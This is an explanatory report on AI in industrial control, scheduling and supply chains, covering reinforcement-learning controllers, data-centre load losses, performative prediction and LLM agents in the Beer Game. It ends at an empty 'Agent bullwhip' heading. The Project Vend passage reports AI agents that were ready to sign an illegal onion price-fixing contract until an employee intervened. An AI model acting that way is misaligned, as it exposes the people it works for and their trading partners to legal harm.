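# AI in industrial control, scheduling and supply chains: how decisions spread and who answers for them

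## Where AI acts in industry and who supplies it

Factories, power grids, warehouses and freight networks have run on automatic control for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds software that learns from data. This software forecasts when a generator will fail, adjusts a building's cooling, or negotiates prices with suppliers. It usually reaches a site through several firms, and its output often feeds into another system, sometimes at another company. When something goes wrong, many people and organisations may have contributed, and each may have seen only part of what happened.

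### Operational technology and its levels

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. It includes a refinery's control system and an office block's heating controls, but not payroll software. The operating company is the firm or public body that runs the plant, grid or warehouse, and the control-room operator is the person who supervises the process and can intervene in it.

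Most OT relies on feedback loops. A sensor measures, say, the liquid level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference, or error. The most common type, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, calculates the valve's movement from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

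Engineers use the Purdue model to describe how these loops connect to the rest of a company. Its levels run from the machinery up to the business offices. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in OT that sorts typical uses by Purdue level. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, led the work.

| Purdue level | What sits there | An example of AI use |
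|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings from the devices serve to train predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that each run a machine or line | A small pre-trained model on the controller detects anomalies |
| 2: Local supervision | Screens and control systems through which people watch one process | Models pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert the control-room operator |
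| 3: Site-wide management | Production-management software and historians, the databases of past readings | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office systems for planning, purchasing and finance | Language models and AI agents speed up business processes |

The agencies place machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, on data the company has exported from the plant.

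Safety and security mean different things in this field. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. A safety function is an action, such as an emergency shutdown, that brings a process to a safe state or keeps it there. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. A model that nobody has tampered with can still be unsafe, for example if it sends a valve to the wrong position. The agencies say plants almost certainly should not let language models make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false output.

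### Kinds of AI in a plant

A predictive model estimates something from data, such as whether a generator will fail in the next 30 days. Nothing in the plant changes until a person or another program acts on the estimate. An optimiser searches for the lowest-cost plan or action that satisfies a list of constraints. Production schedules and delivery routes often come from optimisers.

A reinforcement-learning controller, by contrast, learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The result is a policy, a rule that links each state of the plant to an action. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. After each action the program receives a reward r, a number that falls as gas and electricity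 costs rise and when the water is too cold. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Before the controller operates any real equipment, somebody has to decide how many cents a degree of missing heat is worth, and that person's choice shapes every action the controller later takes.

Language models generate text in reply to text. Engineers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, not just give advice. These categories overlap. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, calls its reinforcement-learning controllers agents, while in logistics and purchasing the word mostly means software built around a language model.

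AI can also write the program that controls a process without running the process itself. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a written description of a sorting line. The agent generated the program, installed it on a small computer and started it with no further human help. This was a toy version, with three coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The finished program followed fixed logic, which the researchers consider safer, but an error in such a program would recur whenever the same conditions did.

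### From advice to action

For questions of responsibility, the kind of model often matters less than how much it can do before a person must agree. The software may only advise, may change set points or orders itself within limits and under supervision, or may act with nobody approving or watching the individual action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats the important distinction as whether a person must approve an action before it happens or may interrupt it. Even the paper's fully automated mode, which suits tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, runs within preset safety constraints.

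At the best-documented chemical plant, AI first advised operators and later acted under supervision. ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at its Yokkaichi site in Japan. Operators at one column were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not managed to do. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a talk about the project that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at a Yokogawa conference.

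The AI began moving the valves itself only after that. Fixed rules limited its actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous operations) stayed active, and operators could switch it off. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch that missed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials jointly announced its formal adoption after a year of testing and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to hold this column's level, so the percentage saved across the whole plant is smaller. According to Sakura, the controller has now run for more than four years without a problem that anyone traced to the model, but this record comes entirely from the firms that built and bought the system.

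Google made the same change earlier in its data centres. In 2016 an AI system began giving operators cooling recommendations, but they found that carrying them out took too much effort. The next version applied the settings directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explained in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits. Efficiency gains over the historical baseline rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The description fits a predictive model joined to an optimiser, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, although people often cite it as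 a success for the method.

The survey does count a later project in two commercial buildings, for which *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. These figures are smaller than Google's but easier to trust, because the team tested the new controller live against the existing one rather than relying on a comparison with past years. In a newer industrial case, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several reinforcement-learning controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), initial results showed that the unit used 10–15% less steam and 10–15% less amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, while a detailed evaluation continued.

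The Darmstadt heating network is a useful check on all this because the researchers had no product to sell. Over 90 simulated days, their learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a three-day live run, it cost slightly more than the old rules, 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the supply temperature fell 3.5 °C short of its target, whereas the old rules had missed by 1.1 °C. The live run was short, and the starting conditions differed between runs. Still, the simulated advantage did not appear in the real network, even though the team had built the simulator carefully and calibrated it on real measurements.

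Software that acts alone is easier to find in purchasing and freight than in process control. Walmart was an early user. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* described a chatbot that closed supplier deals in days, when people had needed weeks. Its maker, Pactum, put the average saving at 3% and said the system had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI to negotiate binding terms at volumes no human team could handle. Pactum counts more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell. At such volumes, staff can set the permitted terms beforehand and check a sample of the results afterwards, but they can hardly read every deal before it takes effect.

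The freight company C.H. Robinson (2026) says it has hundreds of connected agents that quote prices in 32 seconds, process orders in 90 seconds and book appointments across 42,000 locations. In its own analysis, on-time pickup was 7% better when AI handled orders and appointments, but this correlation could partly reflect simpler shipments going to the agents.

One system can have different degrees of influence over different decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with small office shops, an agent set prices and looked for suppliers on its own but needed a person's approval to buy anything. The shops became more profitable over time, but the agent and a second AI that managed it were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids, until an employee stepped in.

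### Who builds it, and what each party can see

The Yokkaichi valve controller began with two model developers, Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which created the learning algorithm together. A model developer knows how the algorithm learns and can change it, but knows nothing about a particular column until the plant sends data.

The next supplier is the equipment vendor, whose control system carries the AI's commands to the valves. Vendors often keep the inner logic of their controllers to themselves, which Lademann and colleagues identify as an obstacle to building accurate simulators. Liu and colleagues describe PLCs as closed product families that tie customers to one supplier. The agencies add that some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

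An integrator connects bought-in components, including AI, into a working installation. Yokogawa also filled this role at Yokkaichi. Its engineers trained the controller and revised it using plant data and reports of its behaviour. Because of the pandemic, they worked through weekly online meetings. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the two teams first met in person at the final debriefing.

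The operating company has the fullest view of the process and the power to stop the AI, but it may not understand the AI's moves. During the 35-day run, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The model's history is also a little unclear to outsiders. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials wrote in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa later said that a new version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial. An investigator would need to know which version was running on a given day.

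Some products also depend on a cloud host, the firm whose remote computers run the model. Google hosted the model for its own data centres, but a factory would more often rent this service. The host can interrupt the computation, and its updates may change the results, yet it sees little of the machinery. The agencies therefore want buyers to ask where a vendor's models run and whether the product works without a constant connection, and both points belong in the contract.

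Trading partners are the parties furthest from the AI. The composition of the material entering the Yokkaichi column varies from day to day, so a feedstock supplier can change the conditions the AI has to handle without knowing that the plant uses AI. A rubber customer sees only the quality and timing of deliveries. Where AI agents place the orders, the seller may not even see the reasons for a purchase. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) expect such agents to shorten the time from detecting a disruption to acting on it from days to minutes.

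### Four ways of answering for harm

Many parties can affect how a single valve is controlled, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. The word "responsibility" adds to the confusion because it covers several different relations. Responsibility could be hard to assign, for example, if a column overflows after a model update, a change in feedstock and a faulty sensor reading all occur on the same day.

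Causal contribution is a factual matter of whose acts or omissions, and which components, helped cause the overflow. The sensor contributed, though nobody would blame it.

Moral responsibility is about whether a person or organisation deserves blame. On most accounts that depends on what they knew or should have known, and on how much control they had.

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a safety regulator, a court or a company's own board.

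Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Some laws impose it without fault, and insurance can shift the cost to a firm that had no part in running the plant.

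## How an AI decision spreads through controllers, schedules and plans

Propagation happens when one system's output changes what a second system does, and the second system's response then affects a third. The harm comes from how the systems interact, and each one may be doing what its builders intended. Engineers who investigate a plant failure usually look first for a broken part, such as a seized pump or a program with a bug. A broken part can start propagation, but replacing it does not stop the next error from spreading the same way.

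*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses the term "cross-system cascade risk" for the risk that a local failure or wrong decision involving AI spreads into other systems. It lists shared models, data flows, optimisation loops and automated decisions among the routes. The review focuses mainly on attackers, but accidental errors can spread by the same routes. A map of pipes and cables would miss some of them, because two plants with no physical connection can run the same model.

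How quickly a decision spreads determines who has a chance to step in. A control loop can pass on an error before anyone looks at a screen, while the consequences of a plan for new power lines may take a decade to appear.

### Seconds to minutes: control

Large plants often stack their control loops, so that one controller's output becomes the next one's set point. On a distillation column, for example, a temperature controller may raise the set point for steam flow, and a flow controller then opens the steam valve until the flow matches. The flow controller cannot check whether the new set point makes sense. If an AI optimiser above both loops works from a wrong reading, the lower loops will accurately carry out its mistake. Fixed limits like those at Yokkaichi cap the size of such a mistake but do not stop errors within the permitted range.

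Whether an error fades or grows depends on how much of it each stage passes on. If each stage multiplies the change it receives by a fixed number g, an initial error e becomes gⁿe after n stages. With g = 0.8, five stages shrink the error to about a third. With g = 1.2, they multiply it by about 2.5. Orders can grow in a similar way as they pass along a supply chain. If the last stage feeds back into the first, the error goes round again. Let G be the multiple for one full trip. For G between 0 and 1, the error settles at e/(1 − G), which is ten times the original when G = 0.9. At G = 1 or above, it keeps growing until it meets a physical or programmed limit.

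An effect can also spread without a chain, when many devices respond to one signal in the same way and their combined response causes a new disturbance. A well-documented case involved data centres in Northern Virginia, although AI made none of the decisions.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes what followed. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the grid.) Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to put it back into service. That usually works because most faults are brief, but this one was permanent, and the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection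 cleared every one correctly. During the faults, the voltage in the area fell to 25% to 40% of normal.

Data centres guard against such dips with backup supplies, powered by batteries or a flywheel, that take over instantly. Battery systems usually return to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. However, some sites also counted the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site switched to backup power and stayed on it until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

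Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had not anticipated losing this much demand at once. Generation now exceeded demand, so the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

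Protection settings caused this event. The switches on the line and the counting scheme both worked as designed, but together they removed as much demand as a city uses. An August 2026 article in POWER Magazine points out that a data centre's own event log would not record the grid's difficulties as a problem, because the centre's backup system had worked.

A larger event followed two years later, on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reviewed it with the local utility, Dominion Energy. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the net fall in demand, about 3,800 MW.) PJM cut generation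 and restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit. Unlike in 2024, when many sites reacted to the same fault, some sites also reacted to the voltage rise that other sites had caused. Rising voltage also drove successive disconnections in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, on a far larger scale.

The rules have developed more slowly than the demand. In May 2026, NERC's alert *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) set out seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting data on each site's protection settings, testing sites before they enter service and installing fault recorders. The companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for leaving the actions undone. One recommendation that directly concerns AI is to review a site's effect on the grid again when its use changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining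 to AI training.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). FERC must approve the standards. The drafts that NERC (2026) opened for comment cover connection studies and modelling data, operational communication, and the coordination of protection. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that the drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

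This first set of standards will not include a ride-through requirement, which would specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. Until then, owners will remain largely free to choose the kind of setting that caused the 2024 event.

Learned controllers could produce the same pattern. If thousands of batteries ran one policy and received one price signal, they might all start charging in the same minute, even though charging then made sense for each owner. A flaw in the policy would also affect all the batteries at once and could cause a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason.

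### Hours to days: scheduling

A schedule absorbs disruptions through slack, such as spare minutes between trucks, a second crew on call or a generator with room to change its output. Unused slack adds to cost, so an optimiser that minimises cost will remove it unless somebody has given it a value in the objective or protected it with a constraint.

In an invented example, a loading dock is open for eight hours a day and needs 30 minutes per truck. With a ten-minute gap after each truck, it can serve 12 trucks a day. If the first is 40 minutes late, the next three start 30, 20 and 10 minutes late, and the fifth is on time. If an optimiser cuts the gap to two minutes, the dock can serve 15 trucks, but the same late arrival delays all 14 trucks behind it, and the last starts 12 minutes late. The combined delay to the later trucks rises from 60 minutes to 350. On a day without delays, the second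 schedule is better, so a trial in a month with few delays could fail to show this drawback.

Freight companies such as C.H. Robinson already use AI agents to book appointments. C.H. Robinson reported a gain in on-time pickup, but only for its own shipments. A late truck may also keep a warehouse crew past the end of its shift or hold up a factory that needs the goods. Those costs fall on other firms, which may not record them.

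Fast software can also repair a schedule. An agent that detects a delay early can move an appointment before the truck arrives, while a human planner might not get to it in time. The effect on the whole network depends on how many free slots remain. If several carriers' agents look for new slots after the same snowstorm, each rebooking leaves fewer for the rest.

On power grids, the schedule made in advance limits what operators can do seconds after a fault. PJM responded to the July 2026 loss of demand by telling generators to produce less. POWER Magazine notes that in such events, a generator already running at its minimum cannot reduce its output further. The cheapest dispatch plan for the expected demand can therefore leave the grid poorly prepared for a sudden drop in demand.

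Liu and colleagues propose connecting schedules to machines more directly. In their design, the agent that writes control programs also answers requests from other agents, including one for production management, and rewrites a program when the requirements change. A change in orders could then alter the control logic on the factory floor without an engineer's involvement. They warn that a language model's errors could lead directly to control failures or physical accidents, and suggest formally verifying the generated programs. So far they have tested the idea only on their bench model with coloured lights.

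### Years: infrastructure planning

Power lines and power stations take years to build, so planners must commit money based on forecasts. Data centres have made demand much harder to forecast. Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2025) reported that the large-load demand under study by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had grown from just under 72 gigawatts to more than 200 gigawatts in 11 months. Some data centres that request a connection may never be built, so planners have to estimate how much of that demand will materialise.

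*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes two current methods of forecasting data centres' demand for power. The California Energy Commission takes the capacity data centres have requested and adjusts it for how likely each project is to go ahead, what share of its capacity it will use and how fast it will grow. Georgia Power uses Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many random outcomes to produce a range of possible totals. Both methods depend on judgements about confidence, although neither depends on AI. With 200 GW of requests, changing the assumed completion rate by ten percentage points moves the forecast by 20 GW, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

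The forecast can then influence the outcome. If a utility builds capacity because of it, that capacity may attract data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the forecast leads to higher connection charges, some developers may leave. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of feedback mathematically. It calls a prediction performative when decisions based on it change the outcome it was meant to predict. One of its examples is a bank that rates a borrower as risky, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

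In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ tries to minimise its average error on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results once people act on the model's predictions. The performative risk is the average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E over Z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(Z; θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ measures the error and E is the average. The problem is difficult because θ appears twice. Changing the model also changes the data its users will judge it on.

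A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives back the same model. Suppose, as an invented example, that 6 GW of data centres will come to a region whatever the utility does, and each forecast gigawatt attracts another 0.4 GW by prompting construction. A forecast of F then leads to actual demand of 6 + 0.4F. A planner who starts with a forecast of 6 GW will observe 8.4 GW, then forecast 8.4 and observe 9.36, and eventually settle at 10 GW. The forecast is then perfectly accurate, but the planner cannot tell from its accuracy that the forecast itself brought in 4 of the 10 GW.

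Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. They also showed that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, which is the average error on the data that result from using the model. In their example, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and its prediction shifts the coin's odds. The model with the lowest risk makes more extreme predictions than the stable one, which push the coin towards a more certain result. A low error can therefore mean that the model has made outcomes more predictable, whether or not that is desirable.

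*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, covers both predictions that fulfil themselves and predictions that make themselves wrong. A warning of a power shortage, for example, could lead to enough new generating capacity to prevent the shortage. Anyone who later compared the forecast with events would conclude that it had failed.

A planner can also try to use the feedback. Mieth (2026), in *Integrated Investment and Policy Planning for Power Systems via Differentiable Scenario Generation*, notes that conventional planning treats demand as an outside input, although subsidies and tariffs help shape it. Mieth trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI often used to generate images, to produce daily demand curves for different policies. It learned from 10,000 examples built on three years of demand data from PJM. In these examples, electric cars could add up to 75% of the current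 yearly peak in demand, centred on about 6 p.m., and flexible charging could spread that load and move it by up to five hours.

The planning program then searches for the cheapest combination of power stations, lines and policies. It can do this because the generator is differentiable, which lets the program calculate how a small change in a subsidy would alter the demand curve and therefore the cost of running the grid. The method accounts for the effect of policy on demand, but it assumes that the planner already knows that effect, which Mieth built into the training examples. If drivers charge their cars differently from the assumed pattern, the utility may have built the wrong power stations before anyone finds out.

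### A purity reading half a point too high

A single error can spread at all of these speeds. In an invented example, a distillation column must make a product that is at least 99.0% pure. Laboratory tests are slow, so a learned model estimates the purity continuously from temperatures and pressures. The plant aims for 99.2% to leave a margin. Its steam supply is limited to 100 tonnes a day, and each tonne of product needs one tonne of steam.

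As a heat exchanger fouls, the relationship between temperature and purity shifts, but the model still applies the old one. Engineers call this loss of accuracy model drift, and here it makes the reading 0.5 percentage points too high. For simplicity, assume that lowering purity by 0.1 percentage points saves 1% of the steam.

| Stage | Purity reading | True purity | Steam per tonne of product | Daily output |
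|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 99.2% | 99.2% | 1.00 t | 100 t |
| The model drifts | 99.7% | 99.2% | 1.00 t | 100 t |
| The optimiser cuts steam until the reading returns to target | 99.2% | 98.7% | 0.95 t | 100 t |
| The scheduler books the spare capacity | 99.2% | 98.7% | 0.95 t | 105 t |

The plant now sells 5% more product, and every tonne is below specification. Only the sensor model has malfunctioned. The optimiser found the cheapest operation that met its purity constraint, the controllers held their set points, and the scheduler filled the available capacity. The control room displays show 99.2% purity, which is on target, and lower energy use.

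Retraining with enough laboratory results would correct the model. But suppose these results are scarce, so the engineers fill the gaps in the training data with the model's own past readings. If 5% of the purity values come from the laboratory and 95% from the model, a new model that averages them will still read 0.475 points too high. Each weekly retraining removes only a twentieth of the remaining error, so the true purity takes 18 weeks to return to 99.0%. If a data-cleaning program discards values that differ from the majority, it will discard the laboratory results, and the error will never shrink.

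*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which a deployed model changes its surroundings and later versions train on the altered data. Unlike the grid forecast, which became accurate because real demand moved to match it, the purity model only appears accurate, because the records contain its own readings in place of the true values. Engineers who test the new model on those records will find an excellent fit, so they also need a measurement that does not depend on the model, such as laboratory results kept out of the training data. Without one, they may not discover the error until a customer complains.

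By then the error may have reached the company's long-term plans. Over the first 18 weeks of retraining, output falls from 105 tonnes a day to about 102 as the error shrinks, but the recorded average is still about 103 tonnes, made with roughly 3% less steam per tonne than before the drift. A planner who uses those figures to design the next plant will order a boiler that is too small, and correcting the sensor model won't fix that.

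### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce serious accidents however well people run them. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts interact in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack. Complexity allows small failures to combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling lets the combination spread before anyone understands it. Adding safety devices, such as the dip-counting scheme in Virginia, may not help because each one adds interactions of its own.

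Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict procedures and central control. He doubted that one organisation could provide both. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with examples of organisations that seemed to do so. On aircraft carriers, crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. The crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. The Berkeley group called these high-reliability organisations and found similar habits in air traffic control and nuclear power.

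The two sides are hard to test against each other, partly because "inevitable" does not specify a rate. If a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year, 500 independent plants have a 99% chance of at least one in ten years. That would fit Perrow's claim, yet any one plant could still have an excellent record. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), examined close calls with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow, in part because organisations had reasons to hide their mistakes and so failed to learn from them. Nancy Leveson and colleagues later raised a different objection to the Berkeley research, that reliability and safety are separate properties. Parts can work reliably and still combine into an unsafe system, as the line switches and backup supplies did in Virginia.

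AI could make Perrow's argument stronger. In the blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, software reliability specialist Hochstein (2026) accepts that AI agents will fix many faults in computer systems but worries about the ones they cannot fix. The agents may keep trying and make the fault worse, and people will arrive late to a problem that now includes the agents' own actions. This is a prediction about software operations, and no industrial case supports it yet. But it points to a weakness in the high-reliability answer, which relies on staff who know the system well, because people who rarely intervene have fewer chances to learn it.

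Perrow's theory of unforeseen combinations explains the Virginia events less well the more often they recur. It fits the July 2024 event well, because the interaction surprised operators. NERC published the mechanism in January 2025. Demand fell by another 1,500 MW or so that February, which left little time to act, but the loss of 3,800 MW came in July 2026, 18 months after the warning, when the danger was already familiar. The high-reliability research does not quite cover it either, because the Berkeley group studied organisations that could change their own practices, whereas a grid operator cannot reset the protection in a customer's building. According to PJM, wind and solar plants had earlier disconnected too readily in the same way, and PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. NERC's May 2026 alert asked grid companies to work with data-centre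 customers on better ride-through, but no binding NERC standard applied to data centres when the July 2026 event came.

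## How unstable orders grow along a supply chain

Errors can grow between companies much as they do between controllers. A shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory, and each firm treats the orders it receives as its main evidence of demand. Small changes in what customers buy can therefore become large changes in what the factory makes. This growth in order swings from the shop up to the factory is called the bullwhip effect. The factory may lose the most money even if it responded sensibly to every order.

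### The Beer Game

Much of the evidence comes from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise. It originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, according to *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025). Each of the four players runs one firm in the chain, from the retailer up through the wholesaler and distributor to the factory. In each week of the game, players choose how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up, except the factory player, who chooses how many to produce.

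*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules of one version of the beer game. Keeping a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1 a week. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks, then 8. Customer demand changes only that once, yet the orders that reach the factory usually swing wildly.

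John Sterman showed in 1989 that players of the beer distribution game paid too little attention to the supply line, the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a retailer wants four more cases in stock and orders four extra, which will take three weeks to arrive. If the retailer forgets about them and orders four extra in each of the next two weeks, 12 extra cases will arrive instead of four. The wholesaler will have seen three weeks of high orders and may conclude that demand has risen.

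### Four causes and a formula

In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified four causes of the bullwhip effect, all of which can affect firms that make no ordering mistakes.

- **Forecasting.** A firm that receives a larger order raises its forecast, and then orders more to cover both the sale and the higher forecast.
- **Batching.** A shop that sells ten cases a week may order 40 every fourth week to fill a truck, so its supplier sees three weeks of nothing and then a large order.
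- **Rationing.** If a supplier runs short and shares out its stock according to the size of each order, customers ask for more than they need.
- **Price changes.** Customers stock up during a discount and buy little afterwards.

Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later designed a Beer Game without any of these four causes. Players knew how likely each level of customer demand was, prices stayed fixed, and nobody had to batch orders or ration supply. Orders still swung, which the researchers traced partly to players neglecting orders they had placed but not yet received.

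The forecasting cause has a well-known formula. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, compared the variance of a retailer's orders, Var(q), with the variance of customer demand, Var(D). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Their retailer follows an order-up-to policy, which means that each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including beer on the way and minus beer it owes, up to a target. It sets the target from the average demand of the last p weeks. If L is the lead time in weeks and demand in one week is independent of demand in any other, then

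Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Suppose L = 2 and p = 5, and ignore safety stock. If the retailer sells one extra case this week, its five-week average rises by 0.2 and its two-week target by 0.4. It orders 1.4 extra cases, one to replace the sale and 0.4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the high week drops out of the average and the order falls by 0.4. Because sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the retailer's orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of its sales. A safety stock that changes with recent forecast errors can only increase this figure, which is why the formula is a lower bound. The model assumes the retailer can return unwanted stock at no cost, which few real shops can do.

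If four firms in a row use this method and each sees only its neighbour's orders, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20 times that of customer demand. If all four see what customers buy, the lower bound depends on their combined lead time of eight weeks and falls to 1 + 16/5 + 128/25, or about 9.3. Sharing sales data therefore cuts the bound by about half, but the factory's orders still vary more than customer demand. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would reduce the bound without shared data to about 2.2, but the firms would be slow to notice a lasting change in demand.

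### AI agents in the Beer Game

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents running on the same language model. Each agent received a written description of its own stock, backlog and latest incoming order, and replied with the number of units to order. For the main reliability tests, the team ran the 25-week game 30 times per model with identical customer demand.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
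|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The last column measures how much the runs differed. (The text of the paper's latest version gives 45% as the top of this range, but $2,103 divided by $4,026 is 52%.) A company that tried GPT-5 mini once could have seen a cost close to the average or more than twice as high, with the same customers and instructions.

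The paper compares AI with student teams at Georgia Tech who had played a 20-week version of the game. The students' costs averaged $3,207, while the best AI setup averaged $652, or 80% less. That setup used a small Qwen model, a spending limit and shared data on customer demand. The paper's text names the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B.

That student average covers 11 teams, after the researchers excluded one with a cost of $208,920. Four expensive games still raise it. The median team spent $1,735, so the best AI arrangement was about 62% cheaper than a typical team. The best student team spent $695.50, almost as little as the best AI arrangement. With GPT-5 mini and no help, the total was $2,142, a third less than the student average but more than the median. The students' results varied more than those of any model in the table, but part of the reason is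 that each team had different people, while the AI runs used the same model each time.

### Agent bullwhip

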